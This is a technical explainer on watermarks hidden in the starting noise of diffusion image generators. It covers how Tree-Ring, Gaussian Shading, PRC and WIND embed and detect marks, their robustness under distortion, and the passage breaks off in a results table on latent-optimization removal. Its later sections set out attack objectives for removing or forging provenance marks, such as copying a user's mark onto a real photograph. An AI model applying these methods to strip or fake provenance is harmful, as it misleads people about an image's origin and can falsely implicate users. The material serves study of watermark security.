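# Do provenance watermarks in diffusion sampling noise survive deliberate latent optimization?

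## What does it mean to watermark a diffusion model's sampling noise?

A diffusion model makes an image by starting from an array of random numbers and removing noise from it step by step. A noise watermark is a secret pattern that the model's operator puts into those starting numbers, with nothing added to the finished image. To check an image later, the operator runs the model backwards to estimate the starting numbers and looks for the pattern there. *Tree-Ring Watermarks* (Wen, Kirchenbauer and colleagues, 2023) introduced the idea; other papers call such marks semantic, latent-noise or latent-based watermarks.

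The watermark is meant to establish provenance, or where an image came from. The operator, or provider, also holds the secret key. It can use the mark for detection, which means recognizing that its own generator made an image, or for attribution, which means naming the user who requested it. Both uses depend on a link between an image and its starting noise that is looser than it first appears.

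### From noise to pixels

Stable Diffusion and FLUX, two widely used families of image generators, are latent diffusion models. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) proposed this design in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* because earlier models worked entirely on full-size pixel images, which took a lot of computation. A latent diffusion model has an autoencoder made up of two networks, an encoder $\mathcal{E}$ that compresses an image into a smaller array and a decoder $\mathcal{D}$ that expands the array back into pixels. In Stable Diffusion 2.1, a 512 × 512 image in three colours (786,432 numbers) becomes a 4 × 64 × 64 array (16,384 numbers). The compressed form of the finished image is called its clean latent, $z_0$.

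The initial noise, $z_T$, has the same shape as the clean latent and consists of 16,384 independent draws from a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Larger models use more draws, with 65,536 in Stable Diffusion XL and 262,144 in Stable Diffusion 3.5.

To train the model, its developers take the clean latent of a real image and mix it with Gaussian noise $\epsilon$:

$$z_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\, z_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\epsilon$$

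Here $t$ is the noise level, from 0 (a clean latent) to $T$ (almost pure noise), and $\bar\alpha_t$ is the share of the signal that remains, which falls from 1 to nearly 0 on a fixed schedule. A network $\epsilon_\theta$ with weights $\theta$ learns to predict $\epsilon$ from $z_t$ and $t$. The network also takes the text prompt as input, but the formulas omit it.

Generation goes the other way, and the rule for each step is the sampler. The standard one in watermarking research is DDIM, from Song, Meng and Ermon (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models*. Each step first uses the predicted noise to guess the clean latent, written $\hat z_0$, and then mixes that guess with the same predicted noise at the next lower noise level:

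$$\hat z_0 = \frac{z_t - \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t)}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}, \qquad z_{t-1} = \hat z_0\,\sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t-1}} + \epsilon_\theta(z_t,t)\,\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_{t-1}}$$

After the last step, often the fiftieth, the decoder turns $z_0$ into pixels.

The DDIM formulas contain no randomness, so the initial noise and the prompt completely determine the image. An older sampler, DDPM, adds fresh noise at every step, so one starting array can lead to very different images. Song and colleagues also showed that DDIM's steps approximate the solution of an ordinary differential equation, a smooth path from noise to image that can be followed in either direction. *Your Latent Mask is Wrong* (2025) explains that FLUX defines its path by such an equation from the outset. A provider that used a sampler with fresh randomness would lose this reversibility. Yang, Fang and colleagues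 (2026), who present a faster inversion method in *FARI*, list this as a limit of every watermark that depends on running the sampler backwards.

### Running the sampler backwards

Inversion is the estimate of the initial noise from a finished image. The provider encodes the image to get an approximate clean latent and then climbs the noise levels one at a time. Solving the DDIM step for the noisier array gives

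$$z_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\;\frac{z_{t-1} - \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\;\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t)}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t-1}}} + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t)$$

The equation cannot be solved for $z_t$ directly, because $z_t$ also appears inside the network on the right. DDIM inversion replaces $\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t)$ with $\epsilon_\theta(z_{t-1},t)$, assuming that the prediction hardly changes over one small step.

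That substitution makes inversion much less accurate. Zeng, Suganuma and Okatani (2026), in *Inverting the Generation Process of Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models*, tested it in the simplest setting, with models that work directly on pixels and take no prompt. They generated images from known noise, inverted them and compared the recovered noise with the original. On faces, DDIM inversion had a mean squared error of 0.80 per number, while guessing zero everywhere would give about 1. The assumption fails worst in the first inversion steps, next to the finished image, even with 1,000 steps. Two methods more elaborate than DDIM inversion reproduced the face images over a thousand times more accurately, yet their noise estimates were worse, with an error of 0.88 (on bedrooms and churches their estimates were better than DDIM inversion's). So two clearly different noise arrays can produce almost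 the same picture.

The missing prompt adds to the error. A provider checking an image of unknown origin does not know the prompt, so it inverts with an empty one. Generators also exaggerate the prompt's influence by a factor called the guidance scale, and inversion cannot undo this without the prompt. In *OSI*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) measured how many of the 16,384 plus and minus signs in the noise of Stable Diffusion 2.1 were recovered correctly: 92.6% at a guidance scale of 1, 85.6% at the common setting of 7.5 and 83.1% at 10. *ONRW* (2026) likewise describes deviations that build up along the path and grow with the guidance weight. Gunn, Zhao and Song (2024) point out in *An Undetectable Watermark for Generative Image Models* that the result is approximate even when the prompt is known.

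The autoencoder's compression also drops fine detail that people barely notice, so encoding a finished image does not exactly recover the clean latent it was decoded from. The loss can be visible in small images. Müller, Lukovnikov and colleagues (2024) observed in *Black-Box Forgery Attacks on Semantic Watermarks for Diffusion Models* that just encoding and decoding a real photograph distorts text and faces. Gunn and colleagues reduce the encoding error by using gradient descent to search for a latent whose decoded image matches the one under examination.

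In practice, changes made to the image after it leaves the provider do more harm than any of this. Yang and colleagues argue that compression, cropping, blur and similar distortions cause most of the error. In Chen and colleagues' tests, the share of correct signs fell from 85.6% on clean images to an average of 66.2% across nine kinds of distortion.

A watermark can still be detected when only 66% of the signs match, because detection does not require recovering the exact noise. If an unmarked image matches a secret pattern of 16,384 signs only by chance, the match will be close to 50%, with a standard deviation of about 0.4 percentage points. A 66% match is about forty standard deviations above that. Chen and colleagues found that ordinary multi-step inversion still detected 99.8% of the distorted images, at a threshold meant to flag one unmarked image in a million.

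This tolerance also helps attackers. *Forging and Removing Latent-Noise Diffusion Watermarks Using a Single Image* (Jain, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2025) starts from the fact that one noise array yields many different pictures under different prompts. The provider inverts all of them with an empty prompt, so detection works only if they all lead back to roughly the same noise. A whole region of clean latents therefore counts as marked, including latents that the provider's model never produced.

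### Other ways to label an image

Most earlier watermarks are patterns that software adds to a finished image. For example, the one included with Stable Diffusion when Wen and colleagues wrote their paper changed a particular frequency in the picture. These images have unmarked originals, and anyone who has both versions can tell them apart. A noise watermark has no unmarked original because it affects which of the many pictures that fit the prompt is generated, slightly changing the layout and detail. Signed metadata is a separate approach, in which the provider attaches a statement of origin to the file and signs it cryptographically. Nobody can forge the signature without the signing key, but a screenshot doesn't preserve the statement. A noise watermark remains in the picture after a screenshot, but the check for it is statistical.

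### Removal and forgery

An attacker may want to remove a watermark or forge one. Removal means changing a marked image so that the detector no longer finds the mark, for instance to pass off a generated picture as a photograph. Forgery means making the detector find the provider's mark in an image the provider did not generate. In an example from Müller and colleagues, a user named Alice requests a picture of a diving cat. An attacker copies the mark from her picture onto a photograph of the moon landing, and the provider's detector then reports the photograph as generated and identifies Alice as its source.

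Gunn and colleagues assume that someone removing a watermark has weaker tools than the provider, since anyone who could generate equally good images would have no need to remove one. They also count a removal only if the image stays good, because ruining the image defeats the purpose. A forger, however, gains nothing from having an excellent generator of their own, because they want the provider's mark.

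Latent optimization can serve either goal. The attacker defines a measure of how far the recovered noise, or a proxy for it, is from what they want, then gradually adjusts the image's numbers to reduce it. They can make these adjustments at three points between noise and pixels.

The attacker can change the initial noise $z_T$ directly. *Provably Secure Diffusion Watermarking Against Removal Adversaries with Batched Detector Access* (Lee and Chang, 2026) uses this setting for its proofs. The attacker receives a watermarked noise array, may alter it by a limited amount, and succeeds if the detector then misses the watermark. This setting is better suited to proofs than to modeling real attacks, because a real attacker starts with an image and must estimate its noise, then generate the image again.

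At the clean latent, the attacker leaves the noise alone and changes the compressed image. Müller and colleagues look for a change $\delta$ that minimizes

$$\big\|\,\mathcal{I}(z_0^{c}+\delta) - z_T^{w}\,\big\|$$

where $\mathcal{I}$ is inversion, $z_0^{c}$ is the clean latent of the image that is to receive the mark, and $z_T^{w}$ is the noise estimated from a marked image. For removal they start from the marked image's own latent and aim at $-z_T^{w}$, the same noise with every sign reversed. The expense lies in tracing the effect of each change through every step of the inversion. Yang and colleagues compress inversion into a single step, for the provider's benefit, and remark that this may also make removal attacks cheaper.

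At the pixels, the attacker changes the picture that the encoder reads. Jain and colleagues minimize

$$\big\|\,\mathcal{E}(x^{c}+\delta) - \mathcal{E}(x^{w})\,\big\| + \lambda\,\|\delta\|$$

where $x^{c}$ is the picture to be altered, $x^{w}$ is a marked picture, and the weight $\lambda$ sets how strongly to penalize visible change. The altered picture looks like one image to a person and resembles another to the encoder. For removal the target is an unmarked image. The method involves no inversion, so the attacker needs no diffusion model at all.

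How realistic an attack is depends on what the attacker must hold. In none of the cases below do they hold the provider's key.

- One marked image. Any customer of the service can request one, and other users' pictures circulate online. Both Müller and colleagues and Jain and colleagues need no more than this from the provider.
- Many images with the same mark. The attacker can average them and compare the result with an average of unmarked images, which exposes a fixed pattern. The estimate improves with the number of images, as *Hidden in the Noise* (2024) explains. A provider that changes its key often makes such a collection hard to assemble.
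- An autoencoder. It need not be the provider's own; Jain and colleagues find that one with similar training data will do.
- A proxy model, meaning a complete diffusion model that the attacker runs in place of the provider's generator, the target model. Müller and colleagues use Stable Diffusion 2.1, whose weights are public, against targets that include FLUX.1.
- Detector access, the ability to submit images and see the verdicts. Lee and Chang separate attackers who send all their queries in one batch from those who choose each query after seeing the last answer. They concentrate on batches because an attacker can spread these over many accounts and so get round a limit on queries.

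### How researchers score marks and attacks

Any detector needs a threshold, which sets its false-positive rate, the share of unmarked images it wrongly reports as marked. The detection rate is the share of marked images it finds at that threshold, so it is hard to interpret without the false-positive rate. Following earlier papers, Müller and colleagues test the Tree-Ring scheme at a false-positive rate of 1% and another scheme, Gaussian Shading, at one in a million. On a million unmarked images, these rates would produce 10,000 false alarms for Tree-Ring and one for Gaussian Shading.

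Evidence for very low false-positive rates comes more from theory than from measurement. *Gaussian Shading* (2024) compares its predicted false-positive rates with measurements on 50,000 ordinary images and finds close agreement. But at a rate of one in a million, 50,000 images should produce no false alarms, so the sample is too small to check that rate directly.

Some watermarks carry a message, such as a user's number. Bit accuracy is the share of the message's bits that the detector reads correctly, and guessing gives 50%. To attribute an image to a user, the provider compares the recovered message with those of all its users. Müller and colleagues simulate 100,000 users and count a success only if the best match is the right user and clears the threshold.

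Attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the detector gives the result the attacker wants. For forgery, it equals the detection rate on the forged images. For removal, it is the share of attacked images in which the detector no longer finds the mark, so a 5% detection rate after an attack means 95% of the removals worked.

The remaining measures compare two images. PSNR (peak signal-to-noise ratio) compares them pixel by pixel, in decibels, and higher values mean a closer match. At 20 decibels the typical pixel error is 10% of the full brightness range, and at 30 it is about 3%. Even small displacements lower PSNR sharply, and Müller and colleagues attribute their low scores partly to edges that moved slightly during optimization. LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) compares an image-recognition network's responses to the two images, which comes closer to human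 judgement than PSNR does. Lower LPIPS values mean greater similarity.

FID (Fréchet inception distance) measures how much two large collections of images differ. A neural network turns each image into a list of features, and FID compares the average and spread of those features in the two collections. A low FID between generated and real images indicates a good generator, so researchers use it to check whether watermarking lowers the quality of a model's images. Because FID compares whole collections, it cannot show how much an attack has damaged a particular image.

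## How do the main schemes write and read the mark?

The main schemes differ in which properties of the initial noise they fix and which they leave random. Tree-Ring fixes some of the noise's low frequencies, Gaussian Shading and the PRC watermark fix the signs of its numbers, and WIND fixes the entire array. These schemes appeared in 2023 and 2024, and many newer ones refine their ideas. Yang and colleagues sort the field into schemes that build on Tree-Ring, schemes that build on Gaussian Shading, and hybrids of the two.

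### Tree-Ring

A Fourier transform rewrites an array as a sum of waves. Each entry of the transformed array is a complex number that gives the strength and position of one wave, and the entries near the centre describe slow waves, which vary broadly across the array. To embed a mark, Wen and colleagues follow three steps:

1. Draw ordinary Gaussian noise and take the Fourier transform of one of its four channels.
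2. Overwrite the entries within ten places of the centre with a secret pattern, the key $k^*$.
3. Transform the result back into noise and generate the image as usual.

The key takes up a little over 300 of the channel's 4,096 entries, or about 2% of the whole noise array.

Wen and colleagues tried three kinds of key. A key of zeros should survive shifts, crops and rotations, but it departs furthest from Gaussian noise, and there is only one such key. A key of random Gaussian values is closest to Gaussian noise, but rotating the image scrambles it. The third kind, which gives the scheme its name, is a set of concentric rings with one random value per ring. Rotating an image rotates its Fourier transform by the same angle, so the rings should stay where they are.

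To look for the mark, the provider inverts the image, transforms the recovered noise $\hat z_T$ and measures the average distance between the key and the entries in the circle $M$:

$$d = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{i\in M}\big|\,k_i^* - \mathcal{F}(\hat z_T)_i\,\big|$$

A small distance means that the mark is present. The provider can choose the cut-off by trying the detector on sample images, or it can compute a p-value, the probability that an unmarked image would match the key this well by chance. The p-value rests on the assumption that an unmarked image inverts to Gaussian noise of some variance $\sigma^2$. The detector estimates that variance as the average of $|y_i|^2$, where $y_i$ are the recovered entries in the circle, and computes

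$$\eta = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\sum_{i\in M}|k_i^*-y_i|^2, \qquad p = \Pr\big(\chi^2_{|M|,\lambda}\le \eta\big), \qquad \lambda=\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\sum_{i\in M}|k_i^*|^2$$

Here $\chi^2_{|M|,\lambda}$ is the noncentral chi-squared distribution, which describes sums of squared Gaussian numbers whose averages are not zero. If the Gaussian assumption holds, a provider that flags every image with $p$ below 0.01 has a false-positive rate of 1%. The test does not work for the key of zeros ($k^*=0$), because the sum divided by the estimated variance then equals $|M|$ whether or not the image carries the mark.

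In the third embedding step, transforming an arbitrary pattern back produces complex numbers, but the generator accepts only real ones, so the software discards the imaginary part. Ci, Yang and colleagues showed in *RingID* (2024) that this unintentionally reduces the expected distance to the key to $\sqrt{3}/2$ of its original value, a drop of about 13%. They credited this shift with much of Tree-Ring's resistance to rotation and cropping, because the rings themselves hardly survive either operation.

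Every key produces the shift, so it helps a provider recognize marked images but not distinguish one user's key from another's. Wen and colleagues left open how many keys their scheme could hold. Ci and colleagues found that it identified the right key for 79% of undistorted images when there were 32 keys, but for only 20% when there were 2,048.

RingID was designed to fix these problems. Each of its eleven rings takes one of two values, +64 or −64, which gives $2^{11}$ = 2,048 keys. These values are much easier to tell apart than random ones. The pattern is symmetrical, so nothing is lost when the software drops the imaginary part. RingID also writes a second key, made of Gaussian noise, into another channel to cover distortions that the rings handle badly. With 2,048 keys, it identified every undistorted image correctly and averaged 82% over a set of clean and distorted images. Cropping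 and rescaling still cut its accuracy to 8%, because enlarging a picture compresses its frequency pattern and the rings no longer line up.

### Gaussian Shading

Gaussian Shading writes a message into the noise, typically 256 bits that identify a user. As *Gaussian Shading* describes it, the provider proceeds as follows:

1. Copy the 256 bits 64 times, which gives one bit for each of the 16,384 numbers in the noise.
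2. Encrypt the copies with a stream cipher, which combines each bit with one bit of a secret, random-looking sequence. The output resembles a series of coin flips.
3. Let each encrypted bit choose one half of the bell curve, negative for 0 and positive for 1, and draw the number at random from that half.

In symbols, the number for an encrypted bit $b$ is

$$z = \Phi^{-1}\!\left(\frac{u+b}{2}\right)$$

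where $u$ is a random number between 0 and 1 and $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a cumulative probability into a position on the bell curve. With $u$ = 0.5, a bit of 1 gives 0.67 and a bit of 0 gives −0.67. Since the encrypted bits behave like coin flips, positive and negative numbers are equally common, and the finished array follows the same bell curve as ordinary noise.

The detector inverts the image, reads the sign of each recovered number and decrypts the resulting bits. It then takes a majority vote among the 64 copies of each message bit. A stream cipher works bit by bit, so a wrong sign corrupts only one copy. If every copy had an independent 60% chance of being right, the majority would be right about 95% of the time.

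Longer messages leave fewer copies of each bit for the vote. Averaged over nine distortions, the scheme read 99.6% of the bits of a 64-bit message correctly, 97.2% at 256 bits and 73.0% at 4,096 bits, where each bit has four copies. The provider can store two bits in each number by cutting the bell curve into four slices of equal probability. That doubles a 256-bit message to 512 bits, but accuracy drops to 86.5% because small errors more easily move a number into the wrong slice.

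### How many bits have to match?

The recovered message rarely matches the original perfectly, so the provider needs a rule for how many matching bits are enough. An unmarked image has no connection to the message, and after decryption its bits should behave like 256 coin flips. On average 128 of them will match, with a standard deviation of 8. The probability that at least $m$ match is

$$\Pr(X\ge m)=\frac{1}{2^{256}}\sum_{j=m}^{256}\binom{256}{j}$$

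The false-alarm rate is 1.18 in a million at $m$ = 166 and 0.62 in a million at $m$ = 167. A provider that wants at most one false alarm per million images must therefore require 167 matching bits, or 65% of the message.

The formula in *Gaussian Shading* counts only images above the threshold, but the detector also accepts images exactly at it. A provider who used the formula as printed would set the threshold at 166, one bit too low.

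Searching many users makes a chance match more likely. If the provider compares an image with the messages of $N$ users, the probability that at least one matches is

$$1-\big(1-\Pr(X\ge m)\big)^N \approx N\cdot\Pr(X\ge m)$$

With 100,000 users and a threshold of 167, about 6% of unmarked images would match at least one user. Bringing the overall rate back to one in a million requires a false-match rate of one in a hundred billion per comparison, which raises the threshold to 182 matching bits, or 71%. The increase is only 15 bits because each additional bit roughly halves the probability of a false match at this end of the distribution.

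*CLaW* (2026), a newer scheme for tracing users, relies on the same coin-flip model and accepts the best match in its user database only if it clears such a threshold. Heavily distorted images usually still match far more bits than the threshold requires. In the original tests of Gaussian Shading, salt-and-pepper noise, which turns scattered pixels black or white, caused the most bit errors, but on average about 240 of the 256 bits still matched. Individual images can fall well below the average. In a simulated search among a million users, the provider named the right user for only 95.5% of images after a strong change in brightness.

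### Leaving the noise distribution unchanged

Tree-Ring changes the distribution of the noise. It gives the noise constant values along rings in its Fourier transform, which ordinary Gaussian noise almost never has, so the generator starts from arrays it would otherwise almost never receive. This can reduce the quality and variety of its images, and it gives outsiders a pattern to look for. Gaussian Shading preserves the distribution, in the sense that nobody without the key can tell a single marked array from ordinary noise.

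That guarantee covers only one image at a time. If the provider keeps the same key and message for a user, all of that user's images start from noise with the same 16,384 signs, and only the sizes of the numbers vary. Gunn and colleagues generated 100 images for each of ten prompts and found that Gaussian Shading made the images more alike, with an average LPIPS distance of 0.65, compared with 0.76 without a watermark. In their example of a rose breaking through ice, the flower was always in the same place.

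The two papers also report different effects on image quality. *Gaussian Shading* found practically the same FID with and without the mark (25.20 and 25.23). Gunn and colleagues found that FID clearly worsened on one set of prompts, from 63.5 to 69.9. They concluded from the earlier paper's code that it apparently drew a new key for every image, which hides the effect of reusing one. Their measurement is closer to how a provider would use the scheme.

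A new key for every image would solve the problem, but the detector would then have to identify each image's key. *Gaussian Shading++* (2025) deals with this by embedding a 32-bit seed in the noise, encoded with the method that Gunn and colleagues use for their entire watermark.

### The PRC watermark

That method is a pseudorandom code, or PRC. Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn introduced it in *Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes* (2024) as a general replacement for the random choices a generator makes. The provider can draw a new sign pattern for every image and recognize all of them with a single key. Even a large collection of these patterns looks random to anyone without the key.

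The key is a secret list of parity checks, each of which names three positions in the noise. For Stable Diffusion's 16,384 numbers, the settings of Gunn and colleagues give about 16,000 checks. To mark an image, the provider goes through four steps:

1. Pick a random sign pattern in which the three signs of every check multiply to +1.
2. Flip about 2% of the signs at random. Without these errors, an outsider with enough patterns could work out the checks by ordinary algebra. With them, the outsider faces a problem called learning parity with noise, which cryptographers believe to be hard.
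3. Apply a fixed secret set of further sign flips, which the detector will undo.
4. Draw ordinary Gaussian noise, keep the size of each number and replace its sign with the sign from the pattern.

The signs in ordinary noise are random and independent of the sizes, so the marked array differs from ordinary noise only in a pattern that outsiders cannot recognize.

The detector inverts the image and asks how many checks still hold. A recovered number close to zero could easily have changed sign, while a large one probably has not, so the detector converts each number $\hat z_i$ into a confidence between −1 and 1:

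$$s_i=(1-2\rho)\,\operatorname{erf}\!\left(\frac{\hat z_i}{\sqrt{2\sigma^2(1+\sigma^2)}}\right)$$

Here $\rho$ is the share of signs flipped in step 2, $\sigma$ is the inversion error that the provider expects, and erf is an S-shaped function related to the bell curve. After undoing the secret flips, the detector multiplies the three confidences of each check. If the product is $\hat s$, the check holds with probability $(1+\hat s)/2$. The detector adds the logarithms of these probabilities and compares the total with a threshold computed for each image from its confidences. *PGID* (2026), which covers several noise watermarks, contrasts this with the fixed thresholds of earlier schemes.

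Gunn and colleagues prove that the false-positive rate stays below whatever limit $F$ the provider chooses. This holds for any image that does not depend on the key, with the probability taken over the random choice of key. The proof, unlike Tree-Ring's p-value, does not rely on an assumption about what natural images look like after inversion.

Parity checks give a weaker signal than direct comparison with the exact pattern. When 66% of the signs are still correct, as in Chen and colleagues' distorted images, direct comparison gives a match about forty standard deviations above chance. Each parity check combines three signs, and an error in any of them can spoil the result, so only about 51.5% of the checks would hold. Over 16,000 checks, that is roughly four standard deviations above chance, enough for a false-positive rate of 1% but not for one in a million. This count treats all signs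 alike, and weighting them by size improves the result.

The PRC watermark can also carry a message. The decoder searches for the sign pattern that best fits all the checks, then reads off the message and a few known test bits. With 20 test bits, the chance of accepting a random result is about one in a million. Gunn and colleagues could still read 512-bit messages after many distortions, and messages of up to 2,500 bits from unaltered images. The decoder is slower than the detector and fails under milder distortion, so a provider may be able to recognize an image as its own but not read the message. *On the Intrinsic Limited Robustness of Latent-Based Watermarking* (2026) counts a PRC message as read only if every bit is correct, a stricter standard than the bit accuracy usually reported for Gaussian Shading.

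Gunn and colleagues call their watermark undetectable, meaning that no efficient algorithm can tell marked images from unmarked ones without the key. *Cryptanalysis of LDPC-Based Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes* (2025) defines resistance to removal as a separate property.

### WIND

WIND, the scheme proposed in *Hidden in the Noise*, uses the noise array itself as the mark, without a message or hidden pattern. The provider numbers its noise arrays, for instance from 1 to 100,000. To produce one, it feeds the array's number and a long secret into a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles them irreversibly, and seeds a random-number generator with the output. The provider can recreate any array this way, so it does not have to store them. An attacker who learns one array cannot work out the others.

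To detect the mark, the provider inverts the image to recover the noise, then finds the array with the highest cosine similarity to it. Cosine similarity is 1 for arrays that point in the same direction and about 0 for unrelated ones. The recovered noise had an average similarity of 0.89 with the true array. Unrelated noise averaged 0 with a standard deviation of 0.008, so a threshold of 0.5 easily separates the two, even among very many candidates.

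Comparing an image with every array takes time, so WIND sorts the arrays into groups and adds a Fourier pattern like RingID's as a group label. The detector reads the label, then searches only that group. The label shifts the noise distribution slightly. The version without groups avoids this shift as long as the provider uses each array only once.

With 100,000 arrays in 2,048 groups, the fast search found an average of 81% of clean and distorted images. It found only 6% of images after cropping and rescaling, because a damaged label sends it to the wrong group. A full search, which checks every array if the group has no match, found 93% of the cropped images and 97% on average. A later scheme, SEAL, ties the noise to the content of the picture to protect against forgery.

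### Compression, cropping and blur

JPEG compression discards fine detail and blurring averages it away, so both tend to destroy the older marks added to finished images, while the picture still looks much the same. A noise watermark suffers less because an edit that preserves the layout and larger shapes keeps the clean latent similar enough for inversion to recover noise resembling the original. Gaussian Shading, the PRC watermark and WIND also spread the mark over the whole image, and the detector can still work if a large part of it is lost.

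*Gaussian Shading* compares the schemes directly, using the researchers' own implementations of all of them. Of the older schemes, DwtDctSvd adjusts frequencies in the finished image, and RivaGAN adds the mark with a neural network. Stable Signature retrains the generator's decoder so that every image carries a mark in its fine texture. The table gives the percentage of marked Stable Diffusion 2.1 images that each detector found at a false-positive rate of one in a million.

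| Distortion | DwtDctSvd | RivaGAN | Stable Signature | Tree-Ring | Gaussian Shading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 96.3 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| JPEG, quality 25 | 1.5 | 21.4 | 19.8 | 99.4 | 99.7 |
| Random crop | 99.9 | 89.1 | 99.3 | 100 | 100 |
| Random area blanked out | 0 | 86.2 | 97.2 | 99.8 | 100 |
| Gaussian blur | 43.2 | 31.6 | 0 | 99.7 | 100 |
| Median filter | 100 | 87.3 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
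| Gaussian noise | 88.4 | 53.5 | 40.4 | 7.7 | 99.5 |
| Salt-and-pepper noise | 0 | 43.1 | 5.2 | 99.4 | 99.7 |
| Shrinking to 25% and restoring | 98.3 | 88.7 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Strong brightening | 7.4 | 38.6 | 84.9 | 9.2 | 97.9 |
| Mean of the nine distortions | 48.7 | 59.9 | 38.5 | 79.5 | 99.6 |

The means in the last row differ from the paper's, which gives Tree-Ring 90.6%. That figure comes from adding the undistorted score to the other nine and still dividing by nine. The same error raises the averages of the other competing schemes, but not Gaussian Shading's.

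Message length also explains part of the gap. At a false alarm rate of one in a million, RivaGAN must match 30 of its 32 bits (94%) and Stable Signature 41 of its 48 (85%), while Gaussian Shading needs only 65%. Under distortion, RivaGAN still read 90% of its bits correctly, compared with 97% for Gaussian Shading, a much smaller difference than the one in their detection rates. But the noise watermarks' advantage under compression and blur is too large for message length to explain fully. DwtDctSvd also carried 256 bits in this test and read only 52% of them correctly after JPEG compression, hardly better than guessing.

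Tree-Ring's apparent robustness depends heavily on which distortions and measure are used. Wen and colleagues report an average AUC of 0.975 over clean images and six distortions. AUC is the probability that the detector ranks a random marked image above a random unmarked one, and guessing gives 0.5. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the same detector found only 69% of the marked images, compared with 45% for the best older mark in that test. *Gaussian Shannon* (2026) reports about 90% detection for Tree-Ring at the far stricter false-positive rate of one in a million, but with different distortions, including a milder change in brightness.

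Robustness to rotation is the most doubtful. Wen and colleagues report an AUC of 0.935 for ring-shaped keys after a 75-degree turn. A reproduction in *Invisible Watermarks* (2024), with 5,000 marked and 5,000 unmarked images, gave an AUC of 0.463, slightly worse than guessing, although its results on undistorted images closely matched the originals. Changing the sampler, the model version and the channel that held the mark did not help. The failure is plausible because Ci and colleagues found that turning the image cuts off its corners, where much of the pattern's energy lies, and that the embedded rings are not truly round.

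Schemes that store bits in the signs of particular numbers have difficulty with rotation and rescaling, which move the image's content so that the detector reads each sign in the wrong place. The nine distortions in the table do not include rotation. Yang and colleagues describe GaussMarker, a hybrid of Tree-Ring and Gaussian Shading, as an attempt to compensate for this weakness. WIND's detector allows for possible rotations and crops during its search, and the full version of WIND found 88% of images after a 75-degree rotation.

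Gunn and colleagues report that JPEG compression at quality 20 lowered the PRC watermark's detection rate from 100% to 94% and visibly blurred the images. They set the false-positive rate at 1%, so this result is not directly comparable with those in the table.

The robustness figures given here are for ordinary distortions, even where the original papers call them "adversarial". Wen and colleagues consider someone who tries to evade detection with common edits such as cropping and compression, without working out which changes would affect the recovered noise. Müller and colleagues accept that Tree-Ring and Gaussian Shading are highly robust to common edits, but they removed and forged both marks by optimizing the latent.

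## Can latent optimization remove the mark?

Latent optimization removes most of the noise watermarks researchers have tested it on, if the attacker has a complete diffusion model. An attacker with only an autoencoder can still remove Tree-Ring, but has much less success against several schemes that mark the whole noise array. Both attacks change the image, sometimes visibly.

### Every key has a region of latents

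Many clean latents invert to noise that matches the same key. Jain and colleagues call the set of these latents the watermark region of the key $k$:

$$R(k)=\{\,z_0 : d(\mathcal{I}(z_0),k)<\tau\,\}$$

Here $d$ measures how far the recovered noise is from the key, and $\tau$ is the detector's threshold. An attacker removes a mark by moving an image's latent out of this region while keeping the picture recognizable, and forges one by moving another image's latent into it.

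To find out whether such a region has a simple shape, Jain and colleagues generated 1,000 images with one key and 1,000 without a mark. They then trained a linear support vector machine, which divides two groups with a flat boundary, on the clean latents. It sorted all 2,000 correctly. That result is weak evidence by itself, because a latent has 16,384 numbers, and in so many dimensions a flat boundary can almost always divide 2,000 points, however one labels them. The better evidence is that when latents were moved at right angles to the boundary, unmarked ones began to pass as marked in one direction and marked ones lost their mark in the other. This is not yet a practical attack, because it needs many images with the same key and gives no control over how the picture changes.

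Lin and Juarez (2025), in *A Crack in the Bark*, found traces of the same separation in Tree-Ring. They followed marked noise through generation and plotted its Fourier transform at each stage. The rings fade as the image takes shape, but remnants stay near the centre of the finished latent. All images with the same Tree-Ring key share these remnants, so an attacker can learn them from a collection. When Gaussian Shading uses a new key for every image, each image has its own region, so an attacker learns nothing from a collection. The two main removal attacks avoid this obstacle by working on one marked image at a time.

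### Two objectives for leaving the region

Müller and colleagues steer by the recovered noise and aim at its negative. To remove a mark, they minimize

$$\big\|\,\mathcal{I}(z_0^{w}+\delta)+z_T^{w}\,\big\|$$

where $z_0^w$ is the marked image's clean latent and $z_T^w$ the noise recovered from it. The attacker computes both terms with a proxy model and counts on the provider's model to react in a similar way.

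The attack can remove the mark before it reaches the negative of the original noise. Partway there, about half the signs match the original, as they would in an unmarked image. When the target was a fine-tuned version of the proxy, the share of message bits that the Gaussian Shading detector read correctly fell from 100% to 45% early in the run, to 16% after a third of the run, and to 2% at the end.

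Jain and colleagues change the pixels of the marked image $x^w$ and look only at what the encoder makes of them:

$$\big\|\,\mathcal{E}(x^{w}+\delta)-\mathcal{E}(\bar{x}^{w})\,\big\|+\lambda\,\|\delta\|$$

Here $\bar{x}^w$ is a blank image in which every pixel has the average value of the marked image's pixels. A blank image is certain to be unmarked and, unlike a real photograph, has no fine detail that would carry over into the altered picture. The penalty on $\delta$ keeps the altered picture from turning blank.

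The method assumes that a latent pulled far enough towards the blank image's latent will leave the region, but the objective does not measure whether it has.

### How often removal succeeded

Müller and colleagues used Stable Diffusion 2.1 as their proxy against four target models: a version of the proxy that they had fine-tuned on anime pictures, Stable Diffusion XL, PixArt-Σ and FLUX.1. The last two have a different network architecture. For each scheme and model, they attacked 100 marked images. The table gives the percentage that the provider still detected after a third of the run and at the end, and the LPIPS distance between the original and attacked Gaussian Shading images.

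| Target model | Gaussian Shading, after a third | Gaussian Shading, end | Tree-Ring, after a third | Tree-Ring, end | LPIPS, after a third | LPIPS, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned proxy | 0 | 0 | 14 | 3 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 0 | 0 | 64 | 12 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
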